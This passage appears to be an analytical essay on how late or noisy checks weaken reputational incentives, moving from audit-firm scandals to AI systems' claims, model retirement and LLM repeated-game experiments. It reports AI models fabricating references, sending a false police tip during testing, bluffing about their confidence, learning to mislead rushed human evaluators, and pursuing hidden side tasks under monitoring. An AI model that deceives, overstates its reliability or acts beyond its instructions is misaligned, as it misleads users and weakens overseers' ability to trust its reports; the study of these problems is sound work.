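Even a well-known scandal may affect only the clients directly involved. In 2017 it became public that KPMG's American firm had obtained confidential information, leaked from the US audit regulator, about inspections of its work. McKenna, Pevsner and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, used transcripts from the later trial to identify the clients whose audits the leak had compromised. Those clients became more likely to leave KPMG, but its other clients did not. KPMG's audit fees apparently did not change, but it earned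 less from other services, and the decline came mainly from the clients in the transcripts.

All of KPMG's clients had learned the same thing about the firm's honesty, so if that was why some left, the clients that stayed should have left too. Those that left may instead have feared the embarrassment of seeing their own names in court documents.

### Who pays for the failure?

ChuoAoyama lost 107 of the 469 clients in Skinner and Srinivasan's sample before anyone expected it to close. That is about six times the 18-client loss that would deter a large firm even if only official sanctions counted. A firm that foresaw such a loss would have ample reason to be honest, even if the loss came after a long delay.

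The partner in charge of an audit can face a very different choice. The AFRC found that more than 80% of the Evergrande engagement partner's revenue came from that one group of companies. If a partner's pay is proportional to revenue, losing such a client would cut that pay to a fifth or less, so the partner would earn at least five times as much by signing a false opinion as by refusing. In the example game, this means g is at least 4. A partner with ten more years to work could resist a g of only 1.22, even if every fraud surfaced after three years.

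PwC could have reduced this temptation by giving the partner other clients or having someone independent make the final decision. According to the AFRC, senior managers never assessed how dependent the partner was on Evergrande. The office that did much of the work also judged its partners mainly on revenue and client relationships. The firm had about 400 clients, and it rewarded partners for keeping Evergrande even though this put its business with the others at risk.

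Only some of the people responsible for the Evergrande audits have been penalized. In April 2026, the AFRC fined two former partners HK$5 million each. One had reviewed the audit team's judgments, and the other had been in charge of quality control. The AFRC's case against the engagement partner was still under way. Caixin also reports criminal investigations on the mainland.

Much of the cost falls on people who didn't work on the failed audit. PwC's Hong Kong firm agreed to set aside HK$1 billion for Evergrande's minority shareholders, without admitting liability. Insurance generally doesn't cover regulatory fines, so audit firms pay them out of reserves and can ask their partners for the rest. Wong reports that several senior partners who advised other industries were considering early retirement to avoid having to contribute. PwC had already parted with the staff who worked on the audit,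 so partners who stayed could end up paying for an opinion that somebody else had signed.

In the Kanebo case, a court gave three of the auditors 18-month prison sentences with three years' probation, and the regulator cancelled the registrations of those whom prosecutors had arrested. The market punished the firm, but when it closed in 2007, many of its other partners took their clients to rivals.

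### Do later audits get better?

A penalty could improve later audits by frightening auditors or by moving clients to better ones. There is some evidence for both. BYU Marriott's *BYU Study* describes research that found auditors who had lived through Andersen's collapse became more sceptical, which helps them notice false figures. The extra frauds that Dyck and colleagues counted at Andersen's former clients also suggest that later audits improved, though the unusual scrutiny that exposed those frauds may not have lasted.

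The results for KPMG in the United States are less encouraging. McKenna and colleagues found that the banks in the trial transcripts estimated their future loan losses less well after the scandal. Auditors are supposed to check these estimates closely. The decline may be because KPMG had lost experienced people or was distracted by the investigation, but the finding doesn't establish the cause.

ChuoAoyama had little time to improve after its suspension. Seven months later, in December 2006, accounting irregularities came to light at another client, the financial company Nikko Cordial, and PwC decided to close the audit firm. The new scandal is weak evidence about whether the reforms were working, because accounting problems often surface long after the audit.

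Closing an audit firm can also weaken reputational discipline on the firms that remain. Murase and colleagues found that reputation influenced clients' choice of a new auditor less after Misuzu closed than after the 2006 suspension. They suggest that the remaining large firms were short of capacity, and that clients now saw less difference in quality between large and small firms. About 21% of Misuzu's clients moved to smaller firms, compared with 8% of ChuoAoyama's the year before. A large company that wants to replace its auditor needs another firm with enough staff to take over the work, and each closure leaves fewer such firms.

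## Which claims by AI systems are checked quickly, slowly or never?

Audit firms mostly make one kind of claim, and a false one usually takes years to come to light. AI systems make many kinds. A computer can check a formal proof within hours, while nobody may ever check a model's account of what it did during a task. The lag and the noise therefore depend heavily on what the claim is about:

| Kind of claim | Time until a check | What can make the check misleading |
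|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Hours | The formal statement may differ from the claim in words |
| Computer code | Minutes for tests, months or years for hidden faults | Tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of |
| Reference or quotation | Minutes, once somebody looks | Very little |
| Forecast | A date known in advance | Luck, and doubt about how to measure the result |
| Advice on health, policy or research | Years | Luck, and ignorance of what other advice would have led to |
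| Account of the system's own conduct | No fixed date, and perhaps never | Missing or private records |

### Proofs that a computer can check

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. The agents had found that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, and checking it took another 17 hours. Anyone can repeat the check without trusting OpenAI, and Quanta Magazine reports that it has given mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve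 certain logic problems, also came with a Lean proof.

A long proof by an AI system is hard to judge without a formal check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps with plausible text because, unlike a human colleague, they have no reputation to lose by being wrong. The proof checker Lean rejects proofs with such gaps. When an AI system solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, the Lean check was finished before Buzzard woke up.

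A formal statement can be checked almost immediately, and the check almost never errs. But people usually hear a claim in ordinary words, and that version can be broader than the formal statement. The Next Web notes that OpenAI published a narrower result on Navier–Stokes than it had announced.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, the mathematician who keeps the database of these problems pointed out that the model had only found published solutions. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, describes a similar case involving 249 pages of machine-checked proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. Two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in the proofs.

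### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can test code within minutes, but passing the tests proves less than passing a Lean check. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, runs automatic tests on AI systems' fixes to problems in real software. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed these tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

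Some of the rejected changes may have worked. The tests may have been enough if the AI system claimed only that its change fixed the problem, but they missed many failures if it claimed that the change was ready to use.

Claims about the same piece of code can take anywhere from minutes to years to check. Some faults show only when customers use the program in an unexpected way, or when another programmer has to change it a year later.

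### References that nobody looked up

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report on the system it uses to penalize jobseekers. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. In August, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, pointed out that the report cited publications that did not exist. A corrected version appeared in October with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee.

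Anyone could have looked up the references in minutes. The lag consists of the wait until somebody looks and the time the check takes, and here it was almost all waiting. A better check would not have shortened that wait. Nobody could have judged by August 2025, however, whether following the report's recommendations would improve the system.

### Forecasts with a date

Forecasts can be checked on a set date, which should make them easy to judge, but the result can still be noisy. One example is a human forecaster's prediction about the "time horizon" of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster describes having predicted early in 2026 that the longest measured horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year,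 with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, which fits the forecast. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizons depend heavily on estimates of how long people take. If those estimates were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true figure could then be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62, both outside the forecaster's range.

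The estimated rate at which horizons double is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. A forecast of the growth rate would have been easier to judge than a forecast of the level, even if both were for the same date.

An AI system can build a track record faster than a human forecaster. A manager who issues one forecast a quarter would take 27 years to supply the 109 results needed for a review, but an AI system could make 109 forecasts in an afternoon. If they all came due within three months, the listener could review them then. But a single model may make the same mistake in many of them, which would make the results weaker evidence than 109 independent ones.

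### Advice that takes years to judge

Suppose an AI system recommends one of two heart drugs. Within ten years, 8% of patients who take the better drug have a heart attack, compared with 10% of those who take the worse one. A heart attack is then only 1.25 times as likely after bad advice as after good advice. At that likelihood ratio, one-off listeners who react to each heart attack can't deter any lie worth more than a quarter of a period's honest earnings (g = 0.25).

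A larger record would help, but by the formula that gave 109 forecasts, listeners would need to follow about 1,200 patients for ten years. A popular AI system might advise that many patients in a morning, so nearly all of the delay would come from waiting for the outcomes, and the model would probably be out of service before they arrived.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, so they don't treat the delay as permanent.

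Advice about research is just as hard to judge by its results, because a promising direction can fail through bad luck and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced. Evaluators therefore ask experts for an early opinion. Kapoor and his co-authors had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks.

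METR has found a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

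Expert opinion shortens the delay in checking a claim from years to weeks, but it introduces a different kind of noise. An expert can recognize a muddled paper but may wrongly dismiss an unusual idea that would have worked. A model's track record on quickly checked tasks is also limited evidence of how well it does on slowly checked ones. For example, a hospital can learn little about the quality of a model's medical advice from a thousand correct proofs.

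### An AI system's account of itself

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had been running an automated test in which the model made up and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer.

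The notification email went to the police's spam folder, and nobody investigated the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, and the police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

As with the Australian references, the evidence existed from the first day, and someone reading the log could probably have seen the problem in minutes. But only Anthropic had the log, and the police could at best have searched for a witness who did not exist. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests.

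We know about these cases because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, so we can't tell from them how many others remain hidden. Outsiders would have to go through the logs to produce an estimate like the one Dyck, Morse and Zingales made for accounting fraud.

Even when outsiders get access, they may be unable to share what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose which findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers know where evidence is missing but still have to trust METR's reading of it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations,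 so access alone would not have settled how much AI is speeding up the research.

Companies can also use one model to check another. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which a monitoring model reviewed an agent's actions for signs that the agent was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. How often the monitor was right depended on the relative strength of the two models. A monitor can read logs far faster than people can, but its detection rate may change when the company introduces a stronger agent.

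### When claims arrive faster than checks

Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims a day and people can check only 20. If they check every claim in order, the backlog grows by 80 claims a day. The last claim of day 10 is number 1,000, and the checkers reach it on day 50, so it waits 40 days. In general, a claim made on day t waits about 4t days, so one made a year after the start waits about four years.

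With g = 1 and r = h = 0.1, the longest tolerable lag was about 3.5 years. The lag in this queue would exceed that limit after about ten months, even though each check took no longer than before and never gave a wrong result.

The lag between a claim and its check can become long even when claims arrive more slowly than they can be checked. If claims arrive at random times and checks take varying amounts of time, the standard queueing formula gives an average lag of 1/(checks per day − claims per day) days. With capacity for 20 checks a day, the average lag is about two and a half hours for 10 claims a day, one day for 19 and ten days for 19.9.

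The checkers could instead check 20 of each day's 100 claims, chosen at random. The lag would then stay under a day, but the other 80 would never be checked. The checkers would have only a 20% chance of finding any particular false claim. If ten of the 100 claims were false, they would find at least one about 90% of the time.

Random selection reduces the detection rate q and the false alarm rate p by the same proportion, so a bad result is as convincing as before. For a check with p = 0.05, q = 0.5 and g = 1, the best value for an honest adviser remains 0.89, but the discount threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.93 because a lie is much less likely to have consequences.

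Finally, the checkers could look at all 100 claims and spend a fifth of the time on each. If this lowered q to 0.3 and raised p to 0.1, the threshold would be 0.91, slightly lower than with random selection, but an honest adviser's best value would fall much further, to 0.5.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the ability to check them is not. Taylor runs an AI company and wants public, standardized testing tools. The most detailed measurements of a shortage of checking capacity come from software.

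### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer ordered staff to double output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

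| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. People therefore reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

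Much of the extra human reviewing was approval without comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The queue also grew, and pull requests by AI took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to final acceptance, after allowing for their size and author. The company had therefore accepted longer waits and apparently quicker checks on a smaller share of pull requests.

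Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. These results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. They may mean that many of the skipped reviews would have caught little, or that the automated reviewers did the job about as well.

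It is weaker evidence about faults that take time to appear. He et al. point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before the code is reverted, and people were now reading a smaller share of the code.

### How often do human checkers accept a wrong answer?

Someone who approves an answer without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have barely read it. An experiment can tell these apart if the experimenters already know the right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports such an experiment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The evaluators had roughly three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

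After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems. An accepted wrong answer is a miss in the example game, so the training lowered q.

Other researchers reviewed the code in 2025 and reported serious bugs in the training set-up. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers from current models.

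The mechanism is still plausible wherever developers train a model on quick human approval, because the model then earns its reward before anyone knows whether its answer was right. A company that noticed more errors getting through might hire more reviewers. That would shorten the queue, but it would do little about this kind of error if the new reviewers were just as short of time and found the same wrong answers convincing.

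## Who pays when an AI system's false claim comes to light?

Reputation can discourage false claims only if a party that influenced the claim still has trust to lose when the claim is shown to be false. An audit firm usually still exists and has clients to lose when an old audit failure surfaces, but an AI system may already be out of service when its false claim is discovered. Three parties could still have trust to lose, each with a different discount factor: the model (one set of trained weights, the numbers that determine its answers), the developer that sells it, and the person or firm that passes the claim on.

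### Models that retire before the check

A model's discount factor depends heavily on when its developer retires it. The table below uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's shutdown list, as they stood in late 2026. It counts each model's service from the date in its name and assumes steady use until its retirement date.

| Model | Months in service | Claims checked before retirement if a check takes 3 months | Claims checked before retirement if a check takes 1 year |
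|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 81% | 25% |
| o3 | 20 | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 90% | 60% |

If a check takes three years, all of these models are out of service before their first results arrive. People probably use a model less once a better one is available, so more of its claims come early and the true shares are somewhat higher. But when few people still use a model, there is also less business to lose.

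These service lives are typical. Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. Google Cloud announces a Gemini model's retirement date once the next stable version is out.

If nobody knew the model's retirement date and 16 months of service always remained on average, the calendar-time formula would allow a lag of 11 months at g = 1 and less than four months at g = 4. In practice, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones. A claim carries no reputational risk for the model if the result of its check arrives after the announced date, as with the retiring surveyor's last surveys.

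Suppose that a paint manufacturer asked Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 February 2026 whether a new coating would survive a year outdoors. The model answered yes, although the manufacturer's own data suggested otherwise. The outdoor test ends on 5 February 2027, but Anthropic retired the model on 5 August 2026. The model would have had the same six months of further use whether its answer was honest or false. The reputational penalty for the false answer is therefore zero, and any gain from giving it, however small, exceeds the penalty. The manufacturer can't penalize Opus 4.1 by no longer consulting it, because requests to a retired model already fail. It can only become warier of Claude Opus 4.8, the replacement Anthropic recommended, which didn't give the advice.

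Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, whatever their track records, so retirement isn't a punishment for false claims. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic repeats its commitment to preserve model weights and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again. If users could then choose among old models by their track records, a verification result that arrived after retirement could still affect the model that made the claim.

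### A lesson for the successor

Developers can also train on errors that come to light, but this changes the next model and leaves the retired model's weights as they were. If the surveyor retired and her apprentice studied her worst mistakes, later buyers would get better surveys, but that prospect would have kept her honest only if she cared how the apprentice turned out. Similarly, retraining a successor penalizes the first model only if that model's conduct depends on what happens to later ones.

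A developer can reduce a model's false answers by penalizing them during training, even if the model doesn't account for future consequences. This works for claims that can be checked quickly, such as proofs, but the results of a year-long outdoor test arrive too late to train the model that predicted them.

The successor model also learns only from errors that somebody found, so it could become reliable only on the questions people check.

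### Do language models respond to the future?

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models behave differently when told that a game is likely to continue. They ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between language models and simple programmed strategies. They told the models the chance that each match would end after any round, and asked them to maximize their total score. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round, mutual defection earned each 1, and a lone defector earned 5. On the adviser's scale, g is therefore 1, and cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

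| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed past the threshold, as the theory predicts. OpenAI's model cooperated most when it had least reason to, and the defectors eliminated it from that tournament. Gemini also mentioned the length of the game more often in its written reasons than OpenAI's model did. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Successful strategies also multiplied during a tournament, so the models faced different opponents in each one.

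*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation between fixed partners hardly changed as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. The theory predicts no change over that range because the threshold in the paper's prisoner's dilemma is 1/2, so the result isn't evidence that the models ignored the future. Comparing repeated games with one-off games is a better test. Across four kinds of game, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation when they played once and 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner.

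Advisers who speak to many listeners once each are more like the players in another experiment, who changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record. The models in that experiment achieved only 32% of the possible gain, and 23% when they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what reputational discipline requires.

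*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports a more conventional result. In its experiment, language models decided whether to help one another and spread gossip about those who didn't. Most of them, especially the reasoning models, cooperated more when their instructions gave a higher discount factor. The experiment used discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, a much wider range than in *CoopEval*.

Other experiments fix the number of rounds. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that models did particularly well in self-interested games such as the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, which matches the "fool me once" rule from the listener's side. This finding shows how GPT-4 punishes, but it is little evidence of whether the threat of punishment would deter it.

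The last round is more revealing, because nobody can punish a defection afterward. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, while people in such experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, much like the strategic surveyor who reports honestly until her final survey. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

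No single discount factor fits all AI models, because some respond to the future roughly in line with the theory and others barely respond to it. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but adds that it may just not tend to reason backwards from the last round.

### From moves to advice

In most of these games, the players choose between two moves, and nobody has private information to report. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) does study communication. It tests whether models are honest when the stated payoffs reward vagueness, but its advisers speak only once and have no future trust to protect.

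*The Confidence Game* comes closest to studying repeated advice. A language model played an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. The researchers told it how likely it was to succeed, and it reported high or low confidence. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and almost never understated its confidence on easy ones.

The experiment also varied the weight on the present fee relative to all later fees. Where one failure would end the user's trust in the agent, the theory predicts that the agent will bluff on every hard task once the present fee is worth more than about 85% of the later ones, because a bluff always earns the present fee and fails about 85% of the time. The model's bluffing rate rose by 12 percentage points at that threshold, but it rose by 16 points in cases where the agent's reputation could survive a failure and later fees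 should have made no difference. The model had underestimated how secure its reputation was, so it bluffed less than a player who understood the game would have.

The incentives also affected how the model judged its own ability. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when the researchers simply asked how confident it was, and by 19 points when a fee depended on its reply.

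All of these payoffs were numbers in a prompt. A deployed model that recommends a drug is not told what it stands to gain or lose, and may behave quite differently. The players in these experiments learned the result of each round before the next, so the experiments do not show how a model behaves when the result is a year away. They also do not test whether a model's conduct depends on what happens to its successor.

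### One name for many models

The developer is a more promising candidate for reputational discipline than the model, because the company and its name outlast each product. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) studies groups whose members share a name. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they judge members partly by their group.

When models share a developer's name, people can pool the results of checking their claims. The formula that gave 109 results for telling an accuracy of 80% from 70% gives about 10,000 for telling 80% from 79%. A surveyor could never supply that many, but a developer whose models make millions of claims could do so quickly if people checked enough of them.

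When products share a name, a false claim by one can also hurt the others. Suppose a developer sells five products, and a false claim by one gains that product four months' earnings but costs ten months' earnings when it comes to light. Under its own name, the product would lose all ten. If customers distrust all five equally, it loses two and the other four lose eight between them. The team behind the product is then two months' earnings better off, while the company is six worse off. An audit partner and the firm have the same conflict of interest. The company therefore has good reason to check the team's work.

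In Tirole's theory, newcomers to a group can also suffer for what earlier members did. If honesty earns them little trust because of the group's bad name, they have less reason to be honest, so the bad name can outlast the people who caused it. One model's exposed errors could therefore reduce the developer's rewards for making its successors reliable.

Customers may reasonably refuse to judge a new model by an old one. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. Cooperating in a game is different from giving honest advice, but these changes suggest that an earlier model's record can be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

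The more readily customers forgive a new model for an old one's errors, the less slow checks deter the developer. If exposure destroys a share s of the developer's future trust, the longest tolerable lag becomes ln(1 + s/g)/(r + h). With g = 1 and r = h = 0.1, that lag is 3.5 years if customers withdraw all their trust, 1.1 years if they withdraw a quarter, and less than six months if they withdraw a tenth.

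Much therefore depends on how large the gain from false answers is. A company with millions of customers gains almost nothing from giving one of them a false answer, just as a large audit firm gains little from any one client. But developers choose how to train a model rather than choosing each answer, and if training that makes it sound more certain also makes it sell better, they gain from all customers at once. They could make such a choice without intending to deceive anyone, since training on quick human approval could also make a model sound more certain.

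Competition makes this temptation stronger. According to endoflife.date, which tracks software releases, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later. Customers choosing between current models can compare them only on what they can check at the time. A developer that gives up sales to be more accurate on questions that take a long time to check may lose its customers before the results prove it right. But a developer that expects to be selling advice to hospitals and governments in twenty years has a great deal to lose from a record of confident errors that will still be attributed to it.

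### Starting again under a new name

A small operator can build an AI agent on somebody else's model, give it a name, and replace that name if it gets a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when people can change names freely. A cheat can always come back as a newcomer, so nobody can punish cheats more harshly than they treat newcomers. Newcomers must therefore earn trust slowly, even if nearly all of them are honest.

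Suppose listeners in the example game ignore every new name for its first k periods. If checks are prompt and accurate, an adviser who lies and starts again loses δ + δ² + … + δ^k. At δ = 0.9 and g = 1, two periods are enough to deter her. An honest newcomer then gets 81% of what she would have earned if listeners had trusted her from the start.

Late checks make this much more expensive. With a lag of four periods (N = 4), she can tell five lies before she has to change her name. The waiting time must satisfy

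(1 + g)(1 − δ^(N+1)) + δ^(N+1+k) ≤ 1,

which requires 12 periods instead of two, and leaves an honest newcomer with only 28% of the full value.

Making listeners wait before they trust a new name deters false claims only if the adviser starts waiting after exposure. An operator who can copy an agent can register several names at once and leave the spares idle until listeners are ready to trust them. The wait then doesn't deter the operator unless listeners also require a record of checked reports under each name.

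Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can sacrifice its reputation to take the money it handles. An agent with a better and longer record attracts more business, so it has more future income to lose but also handles more money that it could take at once. They apply the model to agents that trade on blockchains, which are public ledgers of transactions. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries of agents' identities and reputations. Anyone can read an agent's history there, but its operator can often create another identity at little cost.

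### The person who passes the claim on

Professionals who use AI systems can't change their names so easily. Deloitte, for example, repaid part of its fee for the Australian report with the invented references. Such people and firms are still around when slow results arrive, and their discount factor, the weight they give to future payoffs, is the most familiar one.

They are tempted to skip checking to save time. Suppose that a consultant writes ten reports a year with the help of an AI system and, like the audit partner, expects ten more years of work and discounts the future by 10% a year. Her future work is worth about 50 fees. Checking the system's claims costs her a tenth of a fee per report. If one unchecked report in 50 contains a false claim, half of these claims come to light after a year, and exposure ends her career, then skipping the check costs her an average of 0.41 of a fee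 per report. This is more than the cost of checking, so she checks.

If the system improves until only one report in 500 contains a false claim, the expected cost of skipping the check falls to 0.04 of a fee, and the consultant stops checking. She would also skip the check at the old error rate if exposure cost her only the fee for that report. Clients who blame the AI system might well penalize her no more than that. Losing the trust of one consultant's clients would hardly affect the developer.

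Users who rely on a false claim bear the loss directly. *The Confidence Game* estimates that, because the model exaggerates, users who take its reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could gain by delegating tasks to an honest agent. Users who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss. They couldn't recover the rest because the model often gives the same report for tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

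## What can be done when the truth comes too late?

People who rely on a report can seldom make the truth come out sooner, but they can change other things that decide whether a lie pays. Releasing results in batches reduces the cost of false alarms for very patient advisers. Other remedies work on different quantities:

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Holding back pay until the result is out | Lowers the temptation (g) |
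| Random checks | Raises the detection rate (q) |
| Penalties for inconsistent reports | Makes a lie more expensive if the truth ever shows |
| Scoring reports against other reports | Replaces a late check with an early but less reliable one |
| Training AI systems on simulated or known outcomes | Shortens the lag (N) during training |
| Restating claims so that a computer can check them | Removes the lag and most of the noise for part of the claim |

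### Holding back the fee

Suppose that buyers hold back part of the surveyor's fee until the result of her survey is out, and pay it only if the result is good. They add enough interest to keep an honest survey worth 1 to her. If the part they hold back has a present value of d, a lie gains her only g − d. With late but accurate checks, the discount threshold becomes

δ ≥ ((g − d)/(1 + g − d))^(1/(N+1)).

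With g = 1 and N = 4, holding back half the fee lowers the threshold from 0.87 to 0.80. Holding back the whole fee removes the temptation, no matter how long the lag is.

This also works for a surveyor who is about to retire, because she still wants the money her buyers owe her even though she no longer needs their trust. If she values a pound next month at 99 pence today and is sure of being paid, buyers need to add only about 4% for a four-month wait. If they would owe her nothing once her business closed, a 10% monthly risk of closure would raise that to 59%.

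Buyers can hold back only the fee they pay the inspector. If estate agents offer her four times that fee to pass a bad house, she still gains three times her fee after losing all of it. Holding back pay is also weak against lies that rarely surface. The audit partner with four clients gained a third of a year's pay from each false opinion (g = 1/3). If one fraud in three surfaces, the firm would have to hold back all her pay to deter her through held-back pay alone. If she lost it only after an official sanction, which follows 3.5% of frauds, the firm would have to hold back more than nine years' pay for every year she worked.

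### How long to wait

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) work out when an employer should pay a bonus for a decision whose effects appear gradually. Waiting gives the employer better evidence, but an employee who is more impatient than the employer wants a larger bonus if it comes later.

In the basic model, the employee is risk-neutral and can lose nothing beyond the bonus. The employer should therefore pay the bonus only for the record that points most strongly to good conduct, which for a surveyor might be no faults. Let I(t) be 1 − p/q, where p is the probability of that record at time t after a lie and q is its probability after an honest report. I(t) never falls over time, because the employer can ignore later evidence. A bonus worth B to an honest surveyor is worth only B(1 − I) to a dishonest one, so it deters lying if B × I is at least g, the gain from lying.

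Suppose that faults appear at a rate of 10% a year in houses she passed honestly and 60% a year in houses she lied about, so I(t) = 1 − e^(−0.5t). If her yearly discount rate is five percentage points above her employer's, the bonus costs the employer g × e^(0.05t)/(1 − e^(−0.5t)):

| Wait before the bonus | Value to an honest surveyor | Cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5g | 2.7g |
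| 4.8 years | 1.1g | 1.4g |
| 10 years | 1.0g | 1.7g |

The best wait is 4.8 years. If the gap between the discount rates were 20 percentage points, it would be 2.5 years.

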